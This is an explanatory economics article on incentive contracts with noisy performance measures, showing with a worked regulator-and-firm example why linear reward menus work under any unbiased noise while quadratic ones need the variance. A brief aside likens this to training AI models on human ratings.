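# Incentive contracts with noisy performance measures: linear and quadratic reward schedules

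## What problem does a noisy performance measure create for an incentive contract?

An incentive contract ties one party's pay to a measure of its performance. The principal, such as an employer or a government, sets the pay of the agent, such as a salesperson or a contractor. The agent usually knows something that the principal does not, and most of the theory deals with the consequences. But sales figures, accounts and test scores also contain errors, and a contract can reward only recorded performance. Caillaud, Guesnerie and Rey (1992) studied both problems together in *Noisy Observation in Adverse Selection Models*. They found that rewards linear in the measure can work under any error that averages zero, while quadratic rewards also require the principal to know the error's variance.

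### A regulator and a firm

Suppose a regulator buys a service from a monopoly, such as a water company, and refunds whatever the firm spends. The firm then has little reason to economise, a weakness that the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Jean Tirole* (2014) points out in the older rules that capped a utility's rate of return. So the regulator adds a reward for saving money. Let the firm's performance, x, be the amount by which its true cost falls below some benchmark. Part of that saving comes from the managers' effort, e, and part from the firm's technology, called its type, θ, which the firm knows and the regulator does not.

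The regulator therefore faces both hidden information, because it does not know θ, and hidden action, because it does not see e. Economists often study the two separately. Holmstrom (1979), for instance, analysed hidden action in *Moral hazard and observability* and asked when an imperfect extra signal improves on a contract based on the outcome alone. If the accounts are exact, a regulator that induces the firm to reveal θ can calculate effort as e = x − θ. Caillaud, Guesnerie and colleagues (1987), in their survey *Government Intervention in Production and Incentives Theory*, therefore class this case as a problem of hidden information, even though the regulator does not see effort.

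The regulator cannot do the subtraction with real accounts. It sees a measure y = x + ε, where ε is the accounting error, such as an invoice booked in the wrong year or a shared expense split in the wrong proportions. The noise is unbiased if ε averages zero whatever the firm does. This is a strong condition because it rules out a firm that shifts its costs to another project to look thrifty.

A reward schedule is a rule that turns the measure into a payment. The regulator may offer a single schedule or a menu of schedules, from which the firm picks one before it acts. Laffont and Tirole (1986), in *Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms*, made the menu central to regulation. Earlier work had assumed either that the firm could not change its costs or that the contract had to be linear. Laffont and Tirole dropped both assumptions and searched among all the contracts that the information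 allows.

Two constraints limit what the regulator can offer. Participation requires that every type of firm do at least as well by accepting the contract as by rejecting it. Incentive compatibility requires that each type prefer the option designed for it to those designed for other types. Together, these constraints usually leave the more productive firms with a profit that the regulator would rather not pay. This profit is called the information rent, and a firm earns it because it could pretend to be less productive.

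### The best contract when the accounts are exact

As an example, let the firm's productivity θ be uniform on [0,1]. Performance is x = θ + e, and effort e costs the firm e²/2. Each unit of x is worth 1 to the regulator, which wants to maximize the average of x minus the payment. The firm is risk-neutral, so it judges an uncertain payment only by its average. It earns zero if it rejects the contract.

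Suppose first that the regulator knows θ. An extra unit of effort is worth 1 and costs the firm e at the margin, so the regulator asks every type for e = 1 and pays the firm's cost, 1/2. The regulator's average gain is 1.

Those terms no longer work once θ is private, because a firm can gain by understating it. The regulator would pay 1/2 to a firm that claims θ = 0 and delivers x = 1. A firm with θ = 0.6 can make that claim, deliver x = 1 with an effort of only 0.4 at a cost of 0.08, and keep 0.42, whereas it would keep nothing if it told the truth.

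The regulator could give up on extracting information and let the firm keep the full value of each saving in return for a fixed fee. Loeb and Magat proposed a scheme of this kind in 1979. Every type of firm then chooses e = 1, which is efficient and is the effort the regulator wants. But the least productive firm would refuse a fee above 1/2, so the regulator gains only 1/2 and the firms keep the rest.

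The best contract lies between these extremes, and one can find it by tracking how the rent grows. Write U(θ) for the rent of type θ. A firm slightly more productive than its neighbour can deliver the neighbour's x with slightly less effort, and the saving per unit of productivity is the marginal cost of effort, which is e. To stop the imitation, the regulator must let the rent rise at that same rate:

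U′(θ) = e(θ), and so U(θ) = ∫₀^θ e(s) ds, with U(0) = 0.

Asking type θ for more effort therefore raises the rent of every type above it, and those types make up a share 1 − θ of the population. For the regulator the full marginal cost of effort at θ is e for the effort itself plus 1 − θ in rents paid further up. The benefit is 1. Setting 1 = e + (1 − θ) gives

- effort e = θ and performance x = 2θ,
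- rent U = θ²/2,
- payment θ², the effort cost θ²/2 plus the rent.

The firm with θ = 0.6 now exerts effort 0.6 and delivers 1.2. It receives 0.36, of which 0.18 covers its effort and 0.18 is rent. The most productive firm works as hard as it would under full information, because no firm above it could collect a larger rent. The regulator asks less productive firms for less effort, and the firm at θ = 0 exerts none and earns nothing. The regulator gives up some useful effort to pay less rent, and gains 2/3 on average.

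Since x = 2θ, the payment θ² equals x²/4, so the regulator can do without announcements. It posts the noise-free schedule T(x) = x²/4 and lets the firm choose x. A firm of type θ then maximises x²/4 − (x − θ)²/2. The derivative, x/2 − (x − θ), is zero at x = 2θ, and the second derivative is −1/2, so this is a maximum.

Guesnerie and Laffont (1984) proved, in *A Complete Solution to a Class of Principal-Agent Problems*, that a posted schedule and a procedure based on announcements can achieve the same actions and payments whenever the principal observes the action exactly. They also determined which patterns of behaviour a principal can obtain. A pattern of behaviour in a single action is implementable if some payment rule makes it each type's best choice. Under their single-crossing condition (some technical conditions aside), the payment an agent needs for a little more of the action either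 rises with the agent's type or falls with it. When higher types need less payment, the implementable patterns are exactly those in which the action never falls as the type rises, and the reverse holds when they need more.

In the example the reason takes two lines. Let type θ receive t for delivering x, and type θ′ receive t′ for delivering x′. Neither may prefer the other's deal:

t − (x − θ)²/2 ≥ t′ − (x′ − θ)²/2 and t′ − (x′ − θ′)²/2 ≥ t − (x − θ′)²/2.

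Adding the two inequalities cancels the payments and leaves (x − x′)(θ − θ′) ≥ 0, so the more productive firm must deliver at least as much as the less productive one. The pattern x = 2θ satisfies this condition.

No payment rule can achieve some sensible aims, even with perfect accounts. Guesnerie and Laffont applied their analysis to a firm that its workers run to maximise income per head. A planner would like such a firm to employ more people the more productive it is. But each new worker takes an equal share of the income, so under the usual assumptions about technology, a more productive firm needs more compensation to admit one. As a result, a payment rule can only implement employment that stays level or falls as productivity rises. Noise is therefore to blame for a contract's failure only if some contract could have achieved the intended behaviour without noise.

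### Paying only for an exact hit

With exact accounts, the regulator can also get the same behaviour by asking the firm to announce a type θ′, setting the target 2θ′, and paying θ′² if the firm hits the target and nothing if it misses. No firm gains by missing, and each type prefers its own target, so this contract yields the same effort and payments as T(x). Caillaud and colleagues, in the 1987 survey, call such a contract "knife-edged" and judge it unrealistic because it fails under forecasting and accounting errors.

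If the accounts contain an error with a continuous distribution, the probability that y exactly equals the target is zero, whatever the firm does. The expected payment is therefore zero at every level of effort, so every type sets e = 0. The regulator pays nothing and gets x = θ, which is worth 1/2 on average, compared with 2/3 without the error. If the contract also fines firms for missing the target, no firm signs it. These results are the same whether the error is a thousandth or a half.

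The collapse is less abrupt if the accounts are exactly right with probability p and otherwise off by a continuously distributed amount. A firm that aims at the target for θ′ then expects pθ′² − (2θ′ − θ)²/2, which is largest at θ′ = θ/(2 − p). At p = 0.9, the firm with θ = 0.6 announces about 0.55 and delivers 1.09, where the regulator wanted 1.2. The regulator could correct this by dividing each prize by p, which would make the expected prize θ′² again, but it would have to know p.

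Widening the target requires the same information. The 1987 survey describes such a scheme for a regulator whose audit measures a firm's unit cost with error. The firm earns a bonus B if the recorded figure falls within a distance a of the figure it announced, and pays a penalty N otherwise. Let A be the probability that the error is smaller than a. The regulator sets AB = (1 − A)N, so that an honest firm's expected bonus equals its expected penalty. If the errors are symmetric and small ones are more likely than large ones, a firm that misreports falls outside the band more often and loses money on average. By setting N high enough, the regulator can then bring the firm's announcement as close to the truth as it likes.

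The scheme works only if the regulator knows A. In the running example, with the scheme added to the payments θ′², a regulator that believes half of all errors fall inside the band might set B = N = 10. If the true share is 40 per cent, an honest firm loses 2 on average, far more than the largest rent (1/2), so every type refuses the contract. If the true share is 60 per cent, the regulator pays each firm an extra 2 on average and gets nothing in return. The large stakes that keep the announcements honest also magnify the effect of any mistake about the errors.

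Putting the recorded figure y directly into T, and so paying y²/4, does less harm. But errors in both directions raise the average of y², so the regulator still overpays on average. The size of the overpayment depends on the spread of the errors.

The regulator wants a schedule, or a menu of schedules, that implements the noise-free contract, so that each type again finds x = 2θ its best choice and again receives θ² on average. Individual payments will vary with the error in the accounts, but a risk-neutral firm cares only about the average. The problem is to find which schedules can do this and how much the regulator must know about the error ε to write them down. A solution that requires the whole distribution of ε is of little use to a regulator who has only a rough idea of how accurate the accounts are. The most useful solution would be universal implementation, in which the same menu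 works under every unbiased noise distribution.

### Training on human ratings

Developers of AI systems meet a related problem when they train a model on people's judgements. Raters score the model's outputs or say which of two they prefer. The developer may use those ratings directly or first train a reward model, a second model that learns to predict them. An algorithm then adjusts the original model to raise the expected reward of its outputs. Here the developer is the principal, and the model under training is the agent. Performance is how good an output is by the developer's standard, and the measure is the rating or the reward model's prediction of it. The analogy is loose in places, because a model cannot turn the contract down, so participation has no counterpart, and in ordinary training it does not pick from a menu. The model need not want anything for the argument to hold, since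 "best choice" here means the behaviour towards which training pushes it. But training does act on expected reward, much as a risk-neutral firm does, and that reward includes the raters' errors.

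## Why do linear rewards work under any unbiased noise, and when do they fail?

A linear reward avoids the overpayment that comes from applying the curved schedule T(x) = x²/4 to noisy accounts. Suppose the reward is g + sy, where g is a fixed payment, s is the slope and y is measured performance. An error of 0.3 in the firm's favour adds 0.3s to the reward, and an equal error against it subtracts the same amount. More generally, the average reward at true performance x is g + sx under any error that averages zero, so a risk-neutral firm behaves as it would with perfect accounts.

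But a single line cannot reproduce the noise-free contract. It gives every firm the same incentive for effort, while the regulator in the running example wants more effort from more productive firms. The regulator therefore needs a separate line for each type of firm, and each type must choose the line meant for it.

### The menu of tangents

In the noise-free contract, type θ delivers x(θ) and receives t(θ). Let s(θ) be the slope of T at x(θ). The regulator now invites the firm to report a type θ̂, which may or may not be true, and pays

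t(θ̂) + s(θ̂)(y − x(θ̂)).

The first term is the payment meant for type θ̂. The second adds s(θ̂) for each unit the recorded figure is above the target and subtracts s(θ̂) for each unit it is below. Plotted against performance, the total payment is a line tangent to T at x(θ̂). The line must have the same slope as T at that point because a firm increases its performance until an extra unit costs as much as it earns, and under T this happens at the target.

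In the running example T has slope x/2, which equals θ̂ at the target 2θ̂. The option for θ̂ therefore pays θ̂² + θ̂(y − 2θ̂), or more simply

θ̂y − θ̂².

A firm with θ = 0.6 that reports the truth faces the reward 0.6y − 0.36. It works until its marginal cost of effort reaches 0.6, so it delivers 1.2. It expects to receive 0.72 − 0.36 = 0.36 and, after the cost of its effort, keeps a rent of 0.18, the same as with perfect accounts.

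The distribution of the errors does not affect any of these figures. If the accounts are equally likely to be 0.3 too high or 0.3 too low, the firm receives 0.54 or 0.18, which averages 0.36. If the errors are instead lopsided, with a 25 per cent chance of +0.9 and a 75 per cent chance of −0.3, the firm receives 0.90 or 0.18, which again averages 0.36.

No firm prefers another firm's line. A firm of type θ that reports θ̂ exerts effort θ̂, delivers θ + θ̂, and expects a profit of θθ̂ − θ̂²/2, which is largest when θ̂ = θ. For example, the firm with θ = 0.6 would earn 0.18 by reporting truthfully, 0.175 by reporting 0.5, and 0.16 by reporting 0.8.

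The reason is that T is convex: its slope never falls as x rises, and a convex curve lies on or above all its tangents. In the example, the gap between T(x) and the line for θ̂ is

x²/4 − (θ̂x − θ̂²) = (x/2 − θ̂)²,

which is never negative. So whatever line the firm picks and whatever x it delivers, its average payment is at most T(x), and it cannot do better from the menu than it could from T with exact accounts. Reporting the truth and delivering x(θ) already gives it that much. The argument uses nothing about the error except that its average is zero.

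The firm must choose its line before anyone knows the recorded figure y. If it could choose afterwards, it would take the tangent that is highest at y, which pays T(y). With errors of 0.3 either way, a firm with θ = 0.6 that delivers 1.2 would then collect 0.5625 or 0.2025. The average is 0.3825 instead of 0.36, and the overpayment again depends on the variance.

In 1992, Caillaud and colleagues gave sufficient conditions and necessary conditions for linear schedules to achieve universal implementation. The running example is simple enough that we can derive one condition of each kind directly.

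### Why the schedules have to be straight

No curved schedule can keep the average payment right under every unbiased error, so none can match the tangents and also work in cases where they fail.

The schedule w(y) that type θ picks must pay t(θ) on average at performance x(θ), whatever the unbiased error. If the error takes only two values, −m and +n, with probabilities that make its average zero, the average payment is the height at x(θ) of the line joining the schedule's values at x(θ) − m and x(θ) + n. This line must pass through the intended payment for every m and n. Holding m fixed and varying n shows that every point of the schedule to the right of x(θ) lies on one line through the intended payment. Holding n fixed and varying m shows that the points to the left lie on the same line, so the whole schedule is straight.

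The regulator cannot avoid this by offering several curved schedules and letting the firm switch between them as the errors change. If any of these schedules ever averaged more than t(θ) at x(θ), the firm would earn more than the regulator intended. Each schedule must therefore lie on or below some straight line whose height at x(θ) is at most t(θ). When errors of every size can occur, a schedule that dips below its line averages less than the line, so the firm receives t(θ) only if one of the schedules is in effect straight.

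Each line's slope must match the slope of T at the target, so the tangents are the only candidates. If they fail to produce some pattern of behaviour, no single menu of any kind can produce it under every unbiased error.

### The condition on the slope

A firm that chooses a line chooses a slope s and a fixed part g. In the running example, a firm of type θ facing slope s exerts effort s and delivers θ + s. Its expected payoff, net of effort cost, is g + sθ + s²/2. A steeper line is worth more to a more productive firm because it earns the higher rate on a larger performance.

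Let type θ choose (s, g) and type θ′ choose (s′, g′). Neither may prefer the other's line:

g + sθ + s²/2 ≥ g′ + s′θ + s′²/2 and g′ + s′θ′ + s′²/2 ≥ g + sθ′ + s²/2.

Adding these inequalities cancels the fixed parts and the squares, leaving (s − s′)(θ − θ′) ≥ 0. The more productive firm must therefore face a slope at least as steep as the less productive firm's. Guesnerie and Laffont's condition for exact accounts has the same form, with performance in place of the slope.

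This condition is also sufficient. Suppose that a firm of type θ considers raising its report slightly from θ̂. The new line is the old one turned about the target x(θ̂), which is θ̂ + s(θ̂). On that line the firm delivers θ + s(θ̂), so it stands at a distance θ − θ̂ beyond the pivot. Its profit therefore changes at the rate

(change in slope per unit of θ̂) × (θ − θ̂).

If the slope rises with the reported type, profit increases as the report approaches the truth from below and decreases once the report passes it, so profit peaks at the truth. If the slope falls with the reported type, the truth yields less profit than any nearby report.

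The argument also holds for non-quadratic costs, provided that type is a single number, the firm's utility is quasi-linear (the payment minus a cost that depends on x and θ), and higher types have lower marginal costs. Higher types then deliver more on any given line, so they gain more when it becomes steeper. Where x(θ) rises with θ, a slope that never falls as θ rises also never falls as x rises, which means that T is convex. So the menu of tangents works exactly when T is convex.

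That requirement is stricter than the one for exact accounts, under which performance must not fall as the type rises. Performance in the example is θ + e, so with exact accounts effort may fall by as much as one unit for each one-unit rise in productivity. With linear schedules, effort equals the slope and may not fall at all.

Uniform standards fail this test. Suppose the regulator wants every firm to deliver x = 1. With exact accounts, it can pay 1/2 for x = 1 and nothing otherwise, and every type will comply. A firm of type θ then exerts effort 1 − θ, so more productive firms need flatter lines. But these firms also gain most from steep lines, so they will not choose the flat ones meant for them.

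The best contract in the running example meets the requirement because the regulator asks for effort e = θ. With another distribution of types, the same calculation gives an effort of 1 minus the ratio of the share of firms more productive than θ to the density of firms at θ. This ratio is 1 − θ when types are uniform. Economists usually assume that the ratio does not rise with productivity. If each unit of saving has a constant value and effort has a quadratic cost, this assumption makes the slope rise as required. The requirement can fail if, for example, there are many weak firms, many strong ones and few in between. The low density in the middle raises the ratio there, so the regulator may want less effort from a middling firm than from a weaker one.

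### A contract for which the truth is the worst report

A regulator may also want effort to fall with productivity because savings lose value as they accumulate. Suppose an extra unit of saving is worth 5 − 3x, so that beyond about 1.67 further cuts do harm, perhaps because the firm skimps on maintenance. Types are uniform on [0,1] as before. The regulator again equates the value of an extra unit of performance with its full marginal cost:

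5 − 3(θ + e) = e + (1 − θ), which gives e = 1 − θ/2.

Performance is then x = 1 + θ/2, which rises with θ, so the contract is feasible with exact accounts. The rent is θ − θ²/4 and the payment is 1/2 + θ/2 − θ²/8. The regulator can post this payment as the schedule T(x) = 2x − x²/2 − 1. With exact accounts, a firm facing this schedule chooses the intended x.

But T has slope 2 − x, which falls as x rises, so the curve is concave and lies below its tangents. A firm can therefore earn more than T would pay by using a tangent meant for another type. For a firm with θ = 0.5, three possible reports give the following results.

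| Reported type | Reward | Effort | Performance | Expected payment | Cost of effort | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | y − 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 (true) | 0.75y − 0.21875 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.71875 | 0.28125 | 0.4375 |
| 1 | 0.5y + 0.125 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.625 | 0.125 | 0.5 |

A firm of type θ that reports θ̂ earns its intended rent plus (θ̂ − θ)²/4, so it gains more the further its report is from the truth and earns least by being honest. Firms below 0.5 therefore report 1 and exert effort 0.5, although the regulator wanted between 0.75 and 1 from them. Firms above 0.5 report 0 and exert effort 1, although the regulator wanted between 0.5 and 0.75. The regulator's average gain drops from 3.17 to 2.63. The menu would fail in the same way whatever the size of the errors in the accounts, even if there were none.

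A regulator restricted to straight lines can do much better by giving up the pattern it wanted. Because the slope cannot fall, its best option is to offer every firm the same slope. The best single line here, 0.75y − 0.28125, draws an effort of 0.75 from every firm and leaves the regulator with 3.13 on average, about 0.04 less than the ideal. So the regulator does not always lose much when the convexity condition fails, provided it notices the failure and does not offer the tangents. To recover the original pattern, it would have to bend each reward downwards around its target, which requires knowing the variance of the errors.

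### Cost-sharing contracts

Laffont and Tirole derived menus of this kind in their work on regulated firms. In their model, as Caillaud and colleagues present it in the 1987 survey, the firm produces a quantity q of a public good at a cost C. The regulator observes q exactly but observes C with an error, which may come from the accounts or from forecasting. The firm announces its cost parameter, which determines how much it will produce. It receives a fixed sum, which the regulator can pay before production begins, and then bears a share of the recorded cost. A more productive firm bears a larger share, so it has more reason to economise. In the running example, the slope θ̂ corresponds to this share.

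The survey describes the condition on these contracts geometrically, in a space whose axes are quantity, cost and payment. The contract for each announced type is a straight line, because quantity is fixed and the payment changes in proportion to cost. Together the lines form a ruled surface, which is a surface made of straight lines. Each type has an indifference surface, made up of all the combinations it likes exactly as much as the one intended for it. Each line must be tangent to its own type's indifference surface at the intended point, because otherwise the firm would gain by moving along the line.

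The firm can also switch to a different line, so besides tangency, the survey requires that the ruled surface not cross any of these indifference surfaces. If both conditions hold, the lines work whatever the distribution of the noise.

In the counterexample, tangency holds but the second condition fails. Without a separate quantity, the graph has only two dimensions, performance and payment. For the firm with θ = 0.5, the payments that leave it its intended rent lie on the curve 0.4375 + (x − 0.5)²/2. Its own line touches this curve at x = 1.25. But at x = 1.5, the line for type 0 pays 1, which is above the curve's height of 0.9375. That line crosses the curve, so the firm prefers it to its own. In the convex example, no type's line rises above another type's curve.

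McAfee and McMillan (1987), in *Competition for Agency Contracts*, found a similar result for a principal that chooses among several risk-neutral agents competing for the work. In a broad range of cases, the best contract is linear in the outcome and gives a more able agent a larger share of what it adds at the margin, just as the slope has to rise with the type. The more able agent's effort is therefore closer to the level a fully informed principal would choose.

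Not every optimal contract has this property. In *Menus of Linear Contracts in Procurement with Type-Dependent Reservation Utility*, Evans (2010) reviews attempts to generalise Laffont and Tirole's result, including a paper by McAfee and McMillan and Rogerson's *On the Optimality of Menus of Linear Contracts* (1987). According to Evans, this work showed that a menu of linear contracts is not optimal in general. In Laffont and Tirole's own setting, the payment on top of the refunded cost must be decreasing and convex in cost, which lets the regulator replace the payment rule with its tangents. In a later book, which Evans quotes, Laffont and Tirole warn against treating linearity as a general rule and present it as a feature of a particular class of environments.

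Evans studied firms that can earn more elsewhere if they are more efficient. His examples include drug companies that can sell outside Australia's public prescription scheme and defence contractors with customers in several countries. To attract such a firm, the regulator has to match what it could earn in its other market. Evans found that linear menus still work if this outside profit is sufficiently convex in the firm's cost, but cannot implement the best contract if the profit is concave.

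The rent formula from the running example helps to explain why. In that example, the rent rises with the type at a rate equal to effort, which equals the slope of the line. The rent is therefore convex in θ if and only if the slope never falls. If the regulator leaves each type with exactly its outside profit, and this profit is concave, the slope has to fall as the type rises. For instance, an outside profit of θ − θ²/4 is the rent that each firm was supposed to earn in the counterexample, so it leads to the same falling slopes.

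A regulator may not need the full menu, even where it works. In the running example, the regulator gains 1/2 on average with no reward for savings and 2/3 with the full menu. The best single line, 0.5y − 0.125, gives it 0.625, which is three quarters of the improvement. If the firm can instead choose between no reward and (2/3)y − 4/9, firms with θ above 1/3 choose the second option. The regulator then gains about 0.648, or eight ninths of the improvement. Carroll and Meng (2016), in *Robust Contracting with Additive Noise*, point to work by Rogerson and by Chu and Sappington on a simplified version of Laffont and Tirole's model, where contracts with two straight segments came close to the best possible in some important cases.

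### What happens if the errors do not average zero

So far the regulator has needed to know only that the errors average zero. Suppose instead that the accounts overstate savings by a constant amount b, so that y = x + b + ε. Only the firm knows b.

Since x = θ + e, the recorded figure is (θ + b) + e + ε. A firm of type θ whose accounts are biased by b can produce the same figures at the same cost as a firm of type θ + b with unbiased accounts, so it makes the same choices. In the running example, its report and effort are both θ + b, where the regulator intended θ. With b = 0.1, the firm with θ = 0.6 chooses the line for 0.7, delivers 1.3 instead of 1.2, and expects to receive 0.49 instead of 0.36. If the accounts understate savings by 0.1, the same firm chooses the line for 0.5 and delivers 1.1.

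The pattern does not hold at the ends of the menu, because the menu has no line for a type above 1 or below 0. When b = 0.1, every firm with θ above 0.9 takes the steepest line and exerts effort 1. When b = −0.1, every firm with θ below 0.1 takes the option that pays nothing and exerts no effort.

By contrast, if the regulator offers every firm the same linear schedule, 0.5y − 0.125, effort is 0.5 whatever b is, because a constant error does not change what the firm earns from an extra unit of performance. A bias of 0.1 only adds 0.05 to each firm's expected pay. Carroll and Meng studied a more general version of this property, which they call reliability. In their model, the agent learns the error before choosing its effort, and a linear contract induces the same effort for every error the agent might see. A constant bias that the firm knows is a simple case of such an error.

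The single line keeps effort unchanged, but the regulator still pays more in rewards. With b = 0.1, its average gain under the single line falls from 0.625 to 0.575. Under the full menu it falls only from about 0.667 to 0.657, because the firms also work harder and their extra performance offsets most of the extra reward. A regulator that cares mainly about a predictable level of effort might still prefer the single line, but the menu gives a higher average gain here despite the distorted reports.

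Whether the bias affects the firm's report also depends on whether the firm knows about it. If the firm believes, as the regulator does, that the errors average zero, it picks the line meant for it and exerts the intended effort. The bias then changes only the amount the firm receives, by θb on average. A regulator that discovers b can subtract it from the recorded figure and keep the same menu.

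Subtracting a constant does not help, even with a single line, if the average error depends on what the firm does. Suppose the accounts overstate every saving by a tenth, so y averages 1.1x. A line with slope 0.5 in the recorded figure then has slope 0.55 in true performance, and each firm exerts effort 0.55 instead of the 0.5 that the regulator intended.

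## What does a quadratic reward add, and why must the variance be known?

The menu of tangents fails when the noise-free schedule T(x) bends downward, because the lines then lie above it. The regulator can solve this by bending each line downward until it lies below T. The average reward then depends on the errors in the accounts, but if the bend is quadratic, the errors affect it only through their variance σ², which is the average of ε². A regulator that knows σ² can correct for this effect by adding a constant to the payment.

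### The correction for noise

As with the tangents, the firm reports a type θ̂ before it acts. The regulator now pays

t(θ̂) + s(θ̂)(y − x(θ̂)) − (k/2)[(y − x(θ̂))² − σ²].

The first two terms are the straight line from the menu of tangents. The curvature k sets how sharply the reward bends downward around the target, and the σ² inside the bracket corrects for the noise in the measure.

To find the average payment, let d = x − x(θ̂) be the distance between true performance and the target. The recorded distance is d + ε, and its square is d² + 2dε + ε². The middle term averages zero because ε averages zero at every level of performance, and the last term averages σ². The regulator has already subtracted σ² inside the bracket, so the expected payment is

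t(θ̂) + s(θ̂)d − (k/2)d².

The same parabola would pay this amount if the accounts were exact. The variance does not affect what the firm earns from an extra unit of performance. Without the correction, the expected payment would be too low by kσ²/2 at every level of performance.

Economists developed this approach in the 1980s for agents who have private information and whose choice of effort is unobserved. Picard (1987) treated the two problems together in *On the design of incentive schemes under moral hazard and adverse selection*, and Guesnerie, Picard and Rey (1989) studied the risk-neutral case in *Adverse selection and moral hazard with risk neutral agents*. Caillaud and colleagues (1992) gave necessary conditions for quadratic schedules to implement a given pattern of behaviour.

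Ray (2012), in *Microeconomics 2*, applies the same idea to a seller that cannot measure exactly how much a customer buys. The signs are reversed because the agent, here the customer, makes the payment. The seller offers a family of tariffs that bend upward, chosen so that the lowest tariff at each quantity equals what the seller would charge if it could measure exactly. If each tariff contains the term bq², measurement error raises the average bill by bσ², so the seller subtracts bσ² from the tariff.

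### How sharply the reward has to bend

The parabola for type θ̂ has the same height and slope as T at the target x(θ̂). The parabola's slope falls by k for each unit of x, while the slope of T changes at the rate T″(x), which is negative where T bends downward. If k is at least −T″(x) everywhere, the parabola drops away from the common tangent at least as fast as T does on both sides of the target, so it never rises above T. No option then pays more on average than T would, so the menu works for the same reason as the tangents to a convex T.

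The coefficient k cannot be any smaller if every option has the same curvature. Expanding the square shows that each option is a straight line in y minus the same term, (k/2)(y² − σ²). The firm therefore chooses among straight lines and also pays an average charge of (k/2)x². These lines are the tangents of the curve T(x) + (k/2)x². The charge does not depend on the firm's type, so more productive firms still have lower marginal costs and the condition for linear menus applies. The curve must therefore be convex, with T″(x) + k ≥ 0 throughout the range of performance that the regulator wants.

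With the effort cost e²/2 used so far, this condition limits how slowly performance may rise with productivity. The option for type θ contains a line with slope s(θ) + kx(θ). Since s(θ) equals the intended effort x(θ) − θ, that slope is (1 + k)x(θ) − θ. The slope must not fall as θ rises, so performance must rise by at least 1/(1 + k) for each unit of θ. This minimum is one unit for straight lines (k = 0), half a unit for k = 1, and a tenth of a unit for k = 9. With exact accounts, performance may stay constant as θ rises but must not fall.

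A large enough k can therefore implement any pattern that was feasible with exact accounts, provided that T is smooth. Smoothness fails under a uniform standard. If every firm must deliver x = 1, performance does not rise with θ, and no finite k satisfies the condition. The noise-free schedule then pays only for x = 1, so it has a sharp peak there, and any smooth curve that touches the peak must rise above the schedule on at least one side. Ray mentions mobile-phone plans that include some minutes in the monthly fee and charge for each extra minute. The bill has a similar corner where the included minutes run out, and a quadratic tariff can only round it off.

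The regulator can come close to a uniform standard by asking for x = 0.95 + 0.1θ, which keeps every firm within 0.05 of the target. This requires k = 9. An accounting error of 1 in either direction then reduces the payment by 4.5 through the schedule's curvature alone, while the firm's effort costs it less than 1/2. A risk-neutral firm accepts such swings because the correction offsets them on average, but a firm that is risk-averse or cannot pay large fines may not accept them.

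### Repairing the contract that the lines could not implement

In the earlier counterexample, the regulator wanted an effort of 1 − θ/2, and the noise-free schedule was T(x) = 2x − x²/2 − 1.

Here T″ is −1 everywhere, so the regulator needs k to be at least 1. The table gives the expected profit of the firm with θ = 0.5 for three possible reports, assuming it then chooses the best effort for the option it took.

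| Curvature k | Reports 0 | Reports 0.5 (true) | Reports 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (straight lines) | 0.5 | 0.4375 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.458 | 0.4375 | 0.458 |
| 1 | 0.4375 | 0.4375 | 0.4375 |
| 2 | 0.417 | 0.4375 | 0.417 |

More generally, a firm of type θ that reports θ̂ adds (1 − k)(θ̂ − θ)²/(4(1 + k)) to its intended profit. Misreporting therefore raises profit when k is below 1 and lowers it when k is above 1.

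At k = 1 the report makes no difference, because all the options multiply out to the same schedule:

2y − y²/2 − 1 + σ²/2.

The regulator can post this schedule without asking firms for a report. On average a firm receives 2x − x²/2 − 1, so it increases performance until the marginal payment 2 − x equals its marginal cost x − θ. This gives x = 1 + θ/2, as intended. The regulator's average gain returns to 3.17.

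This result does not depend on the shape of the error distribution. Suppose the accounts have a 25 per cent chance of overstating savings by 0.9 and a 75 per cent chance of understating them by 0.3. The variance is 0.27, so the correction is 0.135. The firm with θ = 0.5 delivers 1.25 and receives about 1.124 if savings are overstated or 0.584 if they are understated, so its expected payment is the intended 0.71875. If the error is instead equally likely to be +0.3 or −0.3, the variance is 0.09 and the correction is 0.045. The firm then receives about 0.944 or 0.494, and its expected payment is again 0.71875.

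The payment peaks at a recorded saving of 2 and falls beyond it, so a firm can receive less for recording a larger saving. A regulator might find this hard to defend in public. The firm aims for a saving between 1 and 1.5, so only errors can take the recorded saving past 2. But if the firm could look at its accounts before filing them, it would have a reason to book an extra expense whenever the recorded saving exceeded 2, and the errors would then no longer average zero.

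In their 1987 survey, Caillaud and colleagues describe a model by Baron and Besanko in which firms also pay a penalty for good measured performance, but for a different reason. The firm cannot change its costs, and the regulator audits firms that announce high ones. If an audited firm's recorded cost turns out to be low, it pays a penalty, because the low cost suggests that it exaggerated. Laffont and Tirole's contracts do not penalise low costs, and Caillaud and colleagues attribute this difference to the unobservable effort in Laffont and Tirole's model.

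### What happens if the regulator gets the variance wrong

Suppose the regulator uses a variance of v in the correction when the true variance is σ². The average payment then differs from the intended one by

(k/2)(v − σ²).

If k is the same in every option, the mistake changes a firm's pay by the same amount whatever the firm reports and delivers. It therefore does not affect which option an accepting firm chooses or how much effort it makes, but it can affect which firms accept the contract.

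In the original running example, T(x) = x²/4, so T″ is 1/2 and the condition allows k to be as low as −1/2, which means the reward may bend upward. At k = −1/2, the options again merge into a single schedule, (y² − σ²)/4. This schedule removes the overpayment that arises when the regulator puts the recorded figure directly into T.

If the regulator assumes a variance of 0.36 when the true variance is 0.16, it deducts 0.09 instead of 0.04, so every firm receives 0.05 too little on average. A firm of type θ was supposed to keep a rent of θ²/2, which is less than 0.05 for types below about 0.32, so these firms refuse the contract. The others accept it and still deliver 2θ. If a firm that refuses delivers nothing, the regulator's average gain falls from 0.667 to 0.611. If the regulator instead assumes 0.16 when the true variance is 0.36, every firm accepts and receives 0.05 too much on average,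 and the regulator's average gain is 0.617.

The regulator does not need to take this risk, because T is convex and the tangents implement the same contract without using the variance. In the counterexample it must weigh the risk, because straight lines cannot produce the pattern it wants. The quadratic schedule there has k = 1, which reverses the effect, so overstating the variance leads to overpayment. The quadratic schedule's advantage over the best single line is only about 0.042. A regulator that overstates the variance by more than 1/12 overpays by more than that amount and would have done better with the line. For instance, if it puts the standard deviation of the errors at 0.5 when it is really 0.4, it uses a variance of 0.25 instead of 0.16 and overpays by 0.045.

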